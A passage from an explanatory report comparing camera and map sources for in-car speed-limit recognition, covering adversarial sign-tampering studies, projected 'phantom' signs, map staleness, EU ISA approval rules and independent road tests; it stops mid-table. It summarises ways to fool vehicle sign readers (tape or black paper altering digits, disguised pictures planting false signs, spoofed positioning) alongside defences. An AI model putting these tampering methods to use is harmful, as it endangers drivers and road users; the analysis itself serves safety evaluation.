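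The acceleration seemed to occur only when the driver first engaged cruise control with the double tap, so the driver had to request the detected speed while the display showed 85. Because a researcher was driving, the test cannot show whether an ordinary driver would have done this on a 35 mph road. Stumpf adds that the cruise control also responded to the vehicle ahead, so the tape could not have made the car drive into stopped traffic.

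It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this chip. McAfee tried a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera. That camera did not appear to make the mistake, but McAfee called the testing "very limited". Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the older camera and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes might contain an EyeQ3. He found no sign that anyone had repeated the test on the other makes. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to change the older cars when McAfee published.

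Radar or lidar could not have revealed the tape, but a map with the original limit would have differed from the camera's reading by 50 mph. McAfee's report does not discuss whether the cars had a stored limit for the test site.

### Seventeen cars and some black paper

Babić, Babić and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars*, compared 17 cars from 14 brands on a nearly empty campus road in Zagreb. Twelve of the cars dated from 2020. This sample gives better evidence about the market than a test of one camera. The team altered the signs with paper instead of computed patterns, so the changes are closer to dirt, damage and crude vandalism.

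The readings that counted came from seven new signs on the course, four for speed limits of 50, 60, 90 and 100 km/h and three no-overtaking signs. Each car drove past them once in each of nine versions, in sunshine at 40 to 60 km/h, while a researcher in the car noted what the display showed.

With unaltered signs, the cars showed 73% correctly, missed about 22% and misread 5%. Most of the misses were no-overtaking signs, which some of the cars do not display at all. Small changes to the symbols raised the share of misread signs to 27% in one version and 14% in another. One change used a piece of black paper to make the 60 look similar to an 80.

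Those percentages include the no-overtaking signs, which the cars mostly missed rather than misread. Babić and colleagues' per-car results include 68 readings of the four speed limits for each version, and performance on these signs alone was worse.

| Version of the speed-limit signs | Correct | Not recognised | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58 | 4 | 6 |
| Red border covered in black | 46 | 16 | 6 |
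| Small changes to the digits, first version | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| Small changes to the digits, second version | 3 | 50 | 15 |

In the first version with changed digits, 13 of the 17 cars misread the 90 sign, ten misread the 100 and nine misread the 60, which no car read correctly. Errors on this scale across so many brands suggest that the systems share a weakness, which could also cause errors in a crowd-sourced map. However, the published results don't give the wrong numbers that the cars read, so it is not certain that the cars misread each sign in the same way.

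Even the errors on clean signs do not look random. Four cars made all six, and three of those four misread the 90 sign again when its border was black. A driver of one of these cars would probably see the same mistake every day on the same road.

When the damage was heavier, with black paper covering half of each sign or graffiti covering the symbols, the cars failed to recognise 98% to 100% of the signs and so hardly ever showed a wrong number. A map can fill the gap when a sign is unrecognisable, but if the damage leaves something resembling another number, the map has to contradict a false reading.

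The study did not compare the cars with human readers. A 60 that looks like an 80 might also mislead a driver, and then only the map or the driver's knowledge of the road would provide the correct limit. The researchers also had no technical data on the cars. Some of the cars may have used maps, but these are very unlikely to have included temporary signs on a campus road. Babić and colleagues consider their conditions a best case because the signs were new, the weather was dry and there was no other traffic. They expect lower accuracy on real roads.

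### From research networks to cars on sale

Many experiments with adversarial patterns do not involve a car. For the 2026 paper *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four research networks with ordinary training classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The paper's new training method raised this to 12 of 16. A car at 35 mph covers that range of distances in about a quarter of a second, so the photographs cover little of the approach, when a car normally reads the sign.

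*The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along the edge of the sign because the researchers reasoned that drivers look at the digits and would notice a change there. They tested printed samples from various distances and angles, again on research networks. If such patches worked on cars, a driver who checked the sign would see the right number and no obvious reason for the car to show a different one.

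Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, examined how well such results carry over to cars on sale. They recreated three published methods for hiding a sign from the software and used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. They designed the attacks on publicly available networks because the cars' own software is secret.

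Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits (one could do both), giving five pairs of car and sign. The team tested six printed patterns on each pair and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The pattern hid the sign every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on networks for which the patterns were not designed.

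Both successful attempts hid a stop sign from the same car. None of the 18 speed-limit combinations hid the 25 mph sign, even on that car. One of the three methods had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four models in these tests.

The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is real, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Earlier papers generally reported the share of camera frames in which an attack succeeded, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Three runs are also few, since a pattern that works 30% of the time would fail in all three about a third of the time.

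The vehicle tests covered only attempts to hide signs, so they do not contradict McAfee's result with a changed digit. A hidden speed-limit sign usually leaves the old limit or no limit on the display, and a map can supply the missing value, whereas a changed digit gives the car a new, false limit.

### Sign memory

The low success rate may be partly because cars store the signs they detect. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking between frames keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign and its location until they had passed it, however long that took.

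Sign memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car but easier to plant a false one, because the car stores a sign after a single detection. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed all ten times, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. To plant a false sign, it must succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

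Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. The number of chances is

m = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance over which the software can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If researchers divide the approach into n stretches and measure an attack's success rate f in each, the estimates for the whole approach are

- hiding: (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)
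- false sign: 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. A 2018 method, tested on a network the attacker knew in full, hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres away. The first formula puts its success over the whole approach at 6.6%. A 2019 method can either hide a stop sign or make one appear. On networks it was not designed for, the formulas put its success at 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear.

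The formulas treat each stretch as an independent trial, but the trials are probably not independent, because a pattern that misleads the software at 20 metres is likely to mislead it at 15 as well. If an attack in the example either succeeded at all ten chances or failed at all ten, both kinds of attack would succeed 50% of the time. Real cases probably fall in between, so hiding a sign is likely to be easier than the formulas suggest, and planting a false one harder.

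The low speed of the vehicle tests may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be in normal driving. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres from the sign. If storing a sign takes one second, a car covering that distance has about 22 chances to do it at 5 mph and about three at 35 mph. With a 50% success rate at each chance, the formula gives a probability of hiding the sign of practically zero at 5 mph and about 11% at 35 mph.

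Neither formula covers a real sign with an altered digit, where the outcome depends on which reading the car keeps. A car that stores its first confident reading may keep an error made at long range, while one that lets later readings replace earlier ones may correct it as it gets closer. McAfee's cars displayed 85 after passing a sign that had been in full view, so a close view did not correct that error.

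In the same tests, all three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign. This timing is correct, since the limit begins at the sign, but a driver checking for errors then has to compare the display with a sign that has just left the field of view.

### Patterns that make a false sign appear

In tests on cars, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found false signs easier to produce, as would be expected if sign memory favours them. Their paper is *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, and two of the researchers had also worked on the hiding tests. The team used an image generator to make pictures that software takes for a particular road sign but that look to people more like a logo or street art. Such a picture could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle,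 so nobody would need to touch a real sign.

The team placed the pictures in front of and to the side of cars from two leading brands, and drove past ten times in each set-up. One car displayed a limit of 5 km/h and the other a warning for children crossing. The overall success rate was 97%. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its sign memory had cleared, so that a detection from one run could not count again in later ones.

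In the road tests, the cars only displayed the signs. The paper's claim that such pictures can cause needless emergency stops is based on a simulation with a stop sign, in which the car stopped in all ten runs. The road tests used only two cars, which is a small sample, and both took place on a sunny afternoon.

Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought they were looking at a real sign, against 90% for an ordinary sign. The disguise was far from perfect, as just 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. A further test with 100 people helps explain the difference between people and software. When the researchers removed the word from a picture of a stop sign, 19% of people still recognised it as a stop sign, while the software recognised it in 82% of images. People relied mainly on the text, and the software more on shape and colour.

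The driver is a better safeguard here than when tape alters a digit, because a driver who looks up sees no speed limit sign. On almost any public road, a limit of 5 km/h would also conflict with the map and fail a plausibility check based on road type.

Filtering the camera image was a poor substitute for such checks. One defence for detecting suspicious patches cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the recognition software then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another left 97% of genuine signs detectable but let 83% of the attacks through. Comparison with a map avoids this trade-off because it does not require telling suspicious patterns from normal ones.

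### Projected signs

Projected signs are the most promising case for a second sensor because they are made of light and have no plate behind them. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, presented in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call such images phantoms. They tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but does not control the car.

The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped in the road when a stop sign flashed in an advertisement on a digital screen. The Mobileye device issued false notifications about projected road signs. A press report excerpted in Machine Learning Times says the team projected signs onto trees and other surfaces at night, and that the device gave the driver a wrong speed limit. TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision* puts the shortest exposure that worked at 0.42 seconds for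 the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device, both short enough for a driver to miss easily.

Software could reduce the problem of very short exposures by requiring a sign to stay in view for longer, but it would then miss some genuine signs, such as one visible only briefly between two trucks.

The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors and still responded to the images. Nassi and colleagues believe this was probably a deliberate "better safe than sorry" policy of acting on what the camera detects even if no other sensor confirms it. This is reasonable for pedestrians, because ignoring a real person is far worse than braking for a false one. A second sensor therefore helps only if the designer lets it overrule the camera.

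For speed limits, a car can follow a stricter rule and require evidence of a physical sign, because if it ignores a real one, it can fall back on the map or the driver. Lidar is better than radar for this, because a tree or a digital screen would not normally return laser light as strongly as a sign's coating does, whereas radar would simply detect a billboard as a solid object. The car can also detect a false speed limit by checking the map, if the projected number differs from the stored one.

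Nassi and colleagues proposed a cheaper check that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks assess whether an object's light, context, surface and depth look real, and the system combines their outputs. In the team's tests, it reached a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. The check is not independent of the sign reader, since both use the same image. It also addresses only false objects, so a genuine sign altered with tape would pass because it has the right light, surface and depth.

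### How often this happens on ordinary roads

All these experiments measure how a car responds to a particular image placed in front of it. How often cars misread signs in normal driving also depends on how common such images are, which none of the experiments measured. Babić and colleagues do say that the kind of damage they tested exists on real roads. McAfee described its work as "highly academic at this time" but maintained that someone could use the method to cause harm.

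Suppose one speed sign in 10,000 has a mark that changes a digit, and half of all cars misread it. Tampering would then cause one misreading per 20,000 signs passed. In the Zagreb test, cars misread about one unaltered sign in 20. If the rate on ordinary roads were similar, errors on unaltered signs would outnumber those from tampering by a thousand to one. The Zagreb rate comes from only six errors by four cars, so it can't be applied to the whole market. But even if the true rate were much lower, tampering would have to be very common to cause as many errors.

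Deliberate tampering could still do harm out of proportion to its frequency, because the person responsible can choose a dangerous place, such as just before a sharp bend.

The test sites also limit the conclusions about maps. A parking roof and a campus road are safe places to test a camera, but a map is unlikely to hold a useful speed limit for either, and certainly not one matching a sign put up for the day. A car that accepted a false reading there might have rejected it on a public road with a reliable stored limit. To find out, researchers would need to put the same signs on mapped roads and record the camera's reading, the map's stored limit and the limit the car displayed.

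## How reliable the map is as a second source

A map could have contradicted several of the false readings in these experiments, but only if its own value was right. There is no agreed figure for how often map values are right. HERE Technologies points out in *ISA data capture, accuracy, and processing* (2022) that the EU's accuracy requirement for intelligent speed assistance applies to the whole system, not the map alone. Van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard warn in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (2025), a guideline for the industry association TISA, that two outside assessors could reach different results without a common framework. They add that map companies compete partly on how they measure quality.

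Most published figures therefore come from companies that sell maps. TomTom's *Speed Limit Maps* reports a 2020 benchmark, weighted towards busy roads, in which HERE's error rate was about 1.5 times TomTom's and that of the navigation app Waze was more than three times TomTom's. TomTom did not give the rates, but its quality target was 95%. If that meant 5% of its limits were wrong, the figures would be about 7.5% for HERE and over 15% for Waze. The ranking is weak evidence because TomTom was comparing itself with its competitors, but even TomTom's own target allows one error in 20.

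### Limits that have changed

HERE estimates that about 10% of speed limits in the EU change each year, so a map that was perfect on release would soon contain errors. If the changes occur evenly through the year, the average share of outdated limits is roughly

r × (L + T/2),

where r is the share of limits that change in a year, L is the delay before a change appears in a released map, and T is the time between updates, with both times in years. The table uses HERE's 10% for r and compares no delay with an assumed delay of three months.

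| Time between updates | Outdated limits, no delay | Outdated limits, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Three months | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| One year | 5.0% | 7.5% |

A three-month delay causes most of the error under monthly or quarterly updates, so sending updates to cars more often helps only a little. These estimates are rough because HERE does not say whether it counts signs, road segments or kilometres, and the formula leaves out entries that were wrong from the start.

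The EU requires at least one map update a year. Euro NCAP's rules were stricter at the time of TomTom's paper: a car that used map data to earn points had to receive automatic updates at least every quarter for six years. Maps in use can be older than these intervals suggest. According to a HERE Technologies customer case study, the maps that EROAD, a supplier to vehicle fleets, stored locally were often three to four months old before it moved to an online service. Auto.cz reports that few in-car maps update online.

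The manufacturer must offer free updates for only seven years. If a different tenth of limits changed each year, a ten-year-old car with no updates after year seven would have about 30% of its limits wrong. The true figure is probably lower, because some limits change repeatedly while others stay the same for decades.

The age of the map affects whether it can serve as a check on the camera. Cars in the Zagreb test misread about one unaltered sign in 20. If the map is also wrong at one sign in 20, which is the average with yearly updates and no delay, the camera and the map are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. With quarterly updates and no delay, the camera would be wrong in about four out of five disagreements. The Zagreb rate is uncertain and the calculation assumes independent errors, but it shows why an up-to-date map should get more weight than an old one.

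According to a recital to the EU's ISA rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), the actual presence of a numerical speed-limit sign should always take precedence over other information in the car. This is sensible where a limit has changed since the map was last updated. But the car detects signs only through its camera, so if a designer gives every camera reading precedence, the map cannot correct a misread digit. The word "actual" arguably allows the system to reject a reading that is probably false.

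### Roadworks, electronic signs and missing roads

Even a monthly map update cannot keep up with limits at roadworks and on electronic signs, which may last a single night or a few minutes. Camera systems scored 94% on electronic signs in Euro NCAP's 2019 tests, according to TomTom's summary. Bahlmann and colleagues assumed that the map would store no limit for roads with electronic signs, which left the decision to the camera. This is better than storing a typical limit, which could conflict with a correct camera reading.

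Map companies now sell live data to fill the gap. TomTom's *Unified Speed Restrictions* describes five layers of permanent limits, including implicit and conditional ones, and a sixth for live and temporary limits. The sixth layer can only contain roadworks that road authorities, contractors or passing cars have reported.

Missing limits used to be a larger problem. In 2008, Bahlmann and colleagues described coverage of rural roads as sparse. By 2022, HERE claimed to have a speed limit for every road segment in the countries covered by the EU rules. Some of these values are better supported than others, because HERE's mix of government data, survey cars, sensor reports and news monitoring varies by region. At the end, HERE checks for abnormal values, such as a limit of 279 km/h, but these checks would be less likely to catch a plausible error, such as an 80 on a road where the limit is 60.

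### The right limit for the wrong road

Even a perfect map gives the wrong limit if the car looks up the wrong road. Unger and Schubert (2018), in *Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems*, a review for the European motoring clubs' federation FIA Region I, discuss an older Belgian trial of a map-based system. The trial's logs did not show how often the satellite signal failed, but its report accepted 70% as a rough estimate of how much of the time the signal was available. The report also named matching the car to the wrong road segment as a main problem, and recommended better dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own movement when the signal is lost.

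Receivers have improved since then, so 70% is probably too low for a current car. But better reception does not remove the ambiguity between neighbouring roads. If a slip road leaves a motorway at three degrees and the position error is five metres, the car has to travel about 95 metres before the two roads are five metres apart, which takes 3.4 seconds at 100 km/h. The direction of travel helps little at such a small angle. During that time, the map may return the motorway's limit of 120 km/h for a car that is already leaving, or the slip road's limit of 50 km/h for one that is staying on the motorway.

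When a car shows the wrong speed limit, it can be hard to tell whether a satellite positioning error is the cause. In *Incorrect Speed Limits causes accidents*, a thread on HERE's map-editing forum, a driver reported repeated errors on dual carriageways, always near a slower road. The errors did not recur in the opposite direction, and the driver blamed the satellite position. But a camera that reads a sign on the slower road would produce the same pattern, because the sign faces only one way. An investigator would need a log of both the camera's reading and the map's limit to tell the two causes apart.

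Someone could also cause a position error deliberately, with a transmitter that imitates satellite signals. A sudden jump of several kilometres would conflict with the car's wheel speed and steering, so the software could reject it. A shift of ten metres onto a parallel road would be much harder to detect and could change the speed limit the map gives. The camera is a useful safeguard because a false satellite position does not alter the signs in view, but it would help only if a clear camera reading could overrule the map.

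### Limits that no sign shows as a number

The best reason to include a map is that many speed limits are implicit, so a camera that looks for digits has nothing to read. According to TomTom's internal data, about 60% of all speed limits in Europe are implicit, and HERE Technologies gives a figure of "up to 60%". The two companies are competitors, but both have an interest in a high number, and neither makes clear whether it counts individual limits or kilometres of road.

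Unger and Schubert, working outside the map business, studied crashes around Dresden and Hanover from 2011 to 2016 in which a car driver's excessive speed was the main cause, using a German database of crashes reconstructed by engineers. In 44% of these crashes, no speed-limit sign was present and the limit followed from the location. Signs indicated only 26% of the urban limits, compared with 60% of the 100 km/h limits.

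These are shares of crashes, not roads, so they neither confirm nor refute the 60%. The group is also small, because excessive speed was the main cause of only 1.9% of injury crashes, which would be about 200 cases in a database sample of 10,742. Even so, a system that reads only numbers would have had no posted limit to read at nearly half of the places where speeding caused a crash.

TomTom's summary of Euro NCAP's 2019 results compares how well camera systems dealt with different kinds of limit.

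| Kind of limit | Average correctness of camera systems |
|---|---|
| Electronic signs | 94% |
| Limits for certain vehicles | 94% |
| Limits in snow | 81% |
| Limits over a stated distance | 75% |
| Limits with a direction arrow | 75% |
| Limits in rain | 69% |
| Implicit limits | 21% |
| Limits at certain times | 13% |

The percentages appear to show how many of the tested systems supported each function, not how many signs they read correctly in traffic. TomTom's overall average of 56% matches the other figures only if implicit limits count three times, once each for motorways, towns and residential areas. Counting them once gives 65%. TomTom's comparison of total scores is even weaker, because the map-based average of 2.9 points out of 3, against 2.4 for cameras, comes from two Tesla models.

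Variation between countries helps explain the low score for implicit limits. Town signs differ across Europe in colour and proportions, and Auto.cz notes that a Swedish town-entry sign is blue with white letters, like a Czech sign for a regional boundary. In Germany the sign that ends a town limit often stands on the left. Hana Stolařová of Valeo told Auto.cz that this complicates recognition because her team's software concentrates on the right side of the road, to avoid advertisements and signs that vandals have turned around. A map with the correct town boundary removes the need to recognise these signs.

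The case for the map has probably weakened since the 2019 results. According to van der Laan and colleagues, the EU's 90% accuracy requirement covers implicit as well as numerical limits, and it has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022. Camera suppliers have therefore had a strong reason to develop software that can read town and motorway signs, as Mobileye has done for its camera-only product. But when a town-entry sign is missing or covered, the map may be the only source for the limit. Unger and Schubert cite a figure from the European Union Road Federation, an industry group, that a third of Germany's 25 million traffic signs are unreadable.

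The map also has an advantage with time-dependent limits, because the software needs only the stored rule and a clock. The Netherlands introduced such limits across its motorway network in March 2020, so a system that ignores the time of day could be wrong for hours every day. The map may also store separate limits for wet roads and for vehicles with trailers, but TomTom's software can select the right one only if the car reports rain or an attached trailer.

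### What crowd-sourcing changes

A crowd-sourced map can reduce the delay before a new limit appears, but the gain depends on traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software needs six matching reports and one passing vehicle in 50 sends them. Six reports would take about nine minutes to arrive on a motorway with 50,000 vehicles a day, three days on a rural road with 100, and a month on a lane with ten. Processing and delivering the change would take more time. Crowd-sourcing therefore works best on busy roads, which survey vehicles and road authorities are also likely to cover well.

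On quiet roads, one resident's car may also send most of the reports. Some cars in Zagreb repeated their own misreadings, so six matching reports from one car are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The software should count how many different cars, and preferably how many different camera systems, sent matching reports.

Removing an old limit from the map takes longer than adding a new one. If a car does not report a sign, the sign may be gone, or a truck may have blocked the view. The software needs more passes to tell which, and until then the map keeps a limit that no longer applies if the sign is gone. Temporary signs at roadworks make this worse, since a limit that entered the map quickly may remain after the workers have left.

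Crowd-sourcing also helps least with implicit limits, where a second source is most useful. A fleet whose cameras cannot interpret a town-entry sign cannot report the limit that begins there. The map company cannot reliably infer the limit from how fast cars drive, because many drivers exceed it. Unger and Schubert cite a European estimate of 40% to 60%. An entry derived from the road type and the town boundary is likely to be more accurate, and it does not depend on the cameras.

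If cameras share a weakness, pooling their readings can put the same mistake on the map, which then no longer provides an independent check. An attacker could exploit this. Ma and colleagues' disguised pictures made two cars detect signs that did not exist, and if such a picture stayed beside a road for weeks, passing cars would report the false sign. An attacker could also send invented reports directly to the map company, if its servers accepted them. Either method would be easier on a quiet road, where a few false reports can outnumber the genuine ones. A company can defend against both by requiring reports from many unrelated cars and comparing each change with official records, though this slows updates.

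### Official speed-limit data

Data from road authorities would be a more independent source, because an authority knows the limit it has set without reading the sign, but progress has been slow. Unger and Schubert found that an influential cost-benefit analysis of ISA had assumed that digital maps would include speed-limit data across Europe by 2010, which was still not the case in 2018. The analysis also left out the public cost of creating and maintaining the maps, on the grounds that it was very small.

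Unger and Schubert also cite a European Commission survey of organisations that work with road and traffic data. The most common difficulty was getting access to existing data (70%), followed by finding out what data was available, missing data (51%) and poor quality (47%). A pilot project involving the European Commission, road authorities and map companies tried to reduce these difficulties with TN-ITS, a common format for reporting changes. An authority that raises a speed limit can then send only that change and its location, so the map company doesn't have to search a new copy of the whole road network to find it.

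Regulation (EU) 2022/670, which took effect on 1 January 2025, regulates such exchange. According to van der Laan and colleagues, speed-limit data must be accessible through a national access point, a central portal in each member state, in a standard format, either TN-ITS or DATEX II. Companies that provide traffic services must include the data once it reaches a minimum quality threshold. The threshold matters because the regulation does not ensure that the data is correct. TISA was still developing a five-star rating to help define the threshold, and expected its first version in early 2025.

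Even an accurate official record can differ from the signs on the road. An authority may officially change a limit before workers replace the sign, or a contractor may leave a temporary sign standing after the order behind it has expired. A driver has to obey the sign, so a car that relied on the record alone could display the wrong limit. The record is still valuable as a check on the camera, because tape on a sign or a fault in recognition software does not affect it.

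Electronic signs are the most direct source of official data, because a computer already sends each limit to the display. In *Evaluation of Traffic Control Systems as ITS Infrastructure for Automated Driving*, Franze, Seydel and colleagues tested whether the same message could reach a car in time. On 23 May 2017, they followed 3,130 messages for lane signs on the A9 and A92 motorways in southern Germany. Each message went from the control centre to the sign, then through a database and a service provider to a mobile device in a test vehicle.

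Messages took 7.1 seconds on average to reach the device, and most took between four and nine seconds. The sign itself accounted for the first 2.7 seconds, so the device lagged behind the sign by about 4.4 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers nearly 150 metres in that time. Only a car that passes the sign during this lag would get the previous limit, which is a far smaller problem than a map with no variable limits at all.

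The measurements have some weaknesses. The messages had no unique identifiers, so Franze and colleagues had to match them by sign, content and time, and could not guarantee that every match was correct. Earlier tests had produced unusable results, partly because the computers' clocks showed different times. The signs were also on two motorway sections with modern connections. The team tested older equipment with 32 messages for route signs, and the average delay was 16.6 seconds, partly because those signs turn mechanically. The device in the car only displayed the information, so the trial tested delivery of the limit and not its use for warnings or speed control.

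## Approval tests and independent road tests

A car shows the driver one speed limit, whatever sources it uses, so the most direct evidence comes from driving a finished car past real signs and comparing its display with the limit in force. In the EU, a car has to pass such a test before it goes on sale, and several independent organisations have run their own tests. Their results depend heavily on how they count errors.

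### What the EU rule requires

The European Commission's regulation on ISA lets manufacturers use a camera, map data, signals from roadside equipment or a mixture, so a map is optional. But the regulation's introductory text describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, with "the greatest real-world performance and reliability". It cites no test results to support this. It also says the map can be very simple, since the outlines of towns and the routes of the main motorways and expressways might be enough. Such a map would help with implicit limits, and the camera would read the numbers on signs.

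Testers check how well a car reads numbers by driving it past at least three different speed-limit signs, including electronic ones. The car must show the right limit no later than two seconds after passing each sign, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. The technical service, a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, chooses and places the signs, whose positions must not be in the car's map. On a public road, the signs must also differ from the ones that normally stand there.

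A car that relies only on a stored map therefore cannot pass the test, because the map does not contain the signs. A car with both a camera and a map must accept the new sign almost immediately, even if the map has another limit for that road. It would fail if it waited for the map to confirm a surprising reading. No corresponding test checks whether the car rejects a misread sign. The regulation covers only signs in good condition, with no damage that affects how they look, so a 35 mph sign with tape on the 3 would not appear in the test.

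Three signs are also a small sample. If errors are independent, a camera that reads 95% of signs correctly would pass 86% of the time (0.95³), and one that reads 80% correctly would pass about half the time. The manufacturer has to use documents to show compliance for the other numerical signs in the EU's catalogue. A similar test uses at least three implicit signs, such as those for a town boundary or a motorway, and the manufacturer can combine it with the road test.

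The road test is where the 90% figure applies. Its measure is distance-based accuracy, the share of the distance driven over which the car had the correct limit:

accuracy = (distance with the correct limit / total distance counted) × 100%

The car must reach 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three types of road: urban roads, rural roads, and motorways or similar fast roads. The route is 400 km long, with at least a quarter of it on each type of road and at least 15% in darkness. The testers may stop after 300 km if the result has settled. The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand, and it must not be so extreme that the choice of roads decides the result.

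Press reports of the rule give the main figures correctly, but Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* presents 250 miles, 90% of the distance and two seconds as parts of a single test. The regulation keeps the two-second test of numerical signs separate from the road test, in which the car only has to adopt a new limit within "a reasonable distance". The article also leaves out the 80% minimum for each type of road. A consolidated version of the European Commission text from September 2023 leaves the permitted sources, the two-second requirement and the rule on automatic activation unchanged.

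### What the road test leaves out

When calculating the 90%, the testers leave out stretches where the sign is missing, partly hidden or turned the wrong way, or where a driver new to the road could not tell whether it applied. They also leave out signs whose meaning is ambiguous because of the time of day, the weather, the type of vehicle or a neighbouring lane. If a limit varies with conditions the system cannot take into account, the car may show the limit for the most common condition.

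These exclusions are reasonable for a rule that, according to its introduction, should not demand more than an average human driver can manage. But they remove many of the places where a second source would be most useful. They also favour the manufacturer, which can ask to have the distance on an excluded stretch counted if the car gets the limit right there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers exclude 40 km of a 400 km route. On the other 360 km, the car is right for 324 km, or 90%. On the excluded stretches, it is right for 20 km and wrong for 20 km, so its accuracy over the whole route is 344 out of 400 km, or 86%. If the testers agree to add back only the 20 correct km, the official result is 344 out of 380 km, or 90.5%.

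One route also cannot represent all of Europe, so for the rest of the EU the manufacturer has to identify difficult situations in the member states and explain in its documents how the car deals with them. If the car uses a map, the manufacturer must also assess how reliable the map is throughout the EU. The technical service then judges whether these steps were adequate. The manufacturer must keep the system at the required accuracy for at least 14 years after building the car, twice as long as it has to provide free map updates.

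The regulation also governs how drivers can switch off or override ISA. The system must switch itself on each time the driver starts the car, and the driver may then turn it off completely or in part. Drivers must be able to override a speed limiter without flooring the accelerator. After an override, the limiter becomes active again if the car detects a lower limit. A driver who overrides one false limit may therefore have to do so again a few hundred metres later if the car detects an even lower one.

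### Mobileye's camera-only system

In July 2023, Mobileye announced that its software had met these requirements with cameras alone, which is the central evidence for the camera-only side. Cameras without maps were already common, and TomTom's *ADAS Map Speed Limits* counts 26 camera-only cars among the 56 that Euro NCAP tested in 2019. But approval of a camera-only system under the EU rule was new. According to Mobileye, the certification covers all 27 EU countries as well as Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, and cars that already have its EyeQ4 or EyeQ6 chip need only new software.

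Mobileye lists several techniques, most of which replace information that other systems take from a map. One part of the software works out which lane a sign applies to, so that a car staying on the motorway can ignore a 50 sign on a slip road. A map-based system would do this by locating the car on the right road.

The software identifies town speed limits by reading the text on the entry sign, because nearly all European town signs carry a place name, whatever their design. When no sign is visible, a classifier infers the type of road from the scene and derives the limit from that. Mobileye does not list the cues the classifier uses, but a central barrier, several lanes and the absence of houses would all suggest a motorway. This method is probably weakest at the edge of a town, because the limit changes at the sign but the houses may begin well before or after it.

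The remaining techniques deal with rare and new signs. Mobileye searches its 400 petabytes of driving footage for unusual signs and uses them to improve the software. It can also send a car the "signature" of a sign introduced after the car was built, which would have helped with the redrawn Swedish warning sign that confused Valeo's system. So a camera-only system also depends on updates, but only for new sign designs, while a map needs an update whenever a limit changes anywhere.

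In about 2020, when the law was still a draft, TomTom predicted in a paper that 90% accuracy "likely cannot be achieved without digital map data". Mobileye's approval shows that this forecast was too pessimistic about cameras. It had some basis at the time, because camera systems had done badly on implicit and time-dependent limits in the 2019 results. Mobileye had to deal with implicit limits to pass the road test, but time-dependent limits mattered much less, because a car may show the limit for the most common condition.

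Mobileye claims that its system "performs better than traditional map-based solutions", but its announcement gives no accuracy figures for any system. The company says that six laboratories in five countries confirmed that the software meets or exceeds the EU standard. This is better evidence than a single test drive, but passing those tests does not show that the system outperforms map-based ones.

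The threshold is also too coarse to rank systems. Suppose a 400 km route consists of 200 stretches of 2 km, and a car has an 88% chance of showing the right limit on each, independently of the others. It would still reach 90% overall by luck about one time in five. A car with a true accuracy of 92% would usually pass, and so would one with 97%, although the first would be wrong on more than twice as much of the road. If one of these cars relied only on a camera and the other used a map, the pass results would not show which was more accurate.

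Mobileye's comparison is with systems that combine cameras and "low-resolution maps". Even if its claim is right about those systems, it may not hold for systems with detailed, frequently updated maps. To settle the question, an independent tester would have to drive both kinds of system over the same route at the same time and publish the errors of each.

### Thatcham's test of three cars

The most informative independent figures were published in June 2026 by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers. Auto Express reports that Thatcham's team drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks and a little over 4,500 miles, on a wide variety of roads. The team calculated both the distance-based accuracy that the EU uses and event-based accuracy, which is the share of speed-limit changes after which the car showed the correct limit. According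 to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the team disregarded delays of up to two seconds after a sign.

| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
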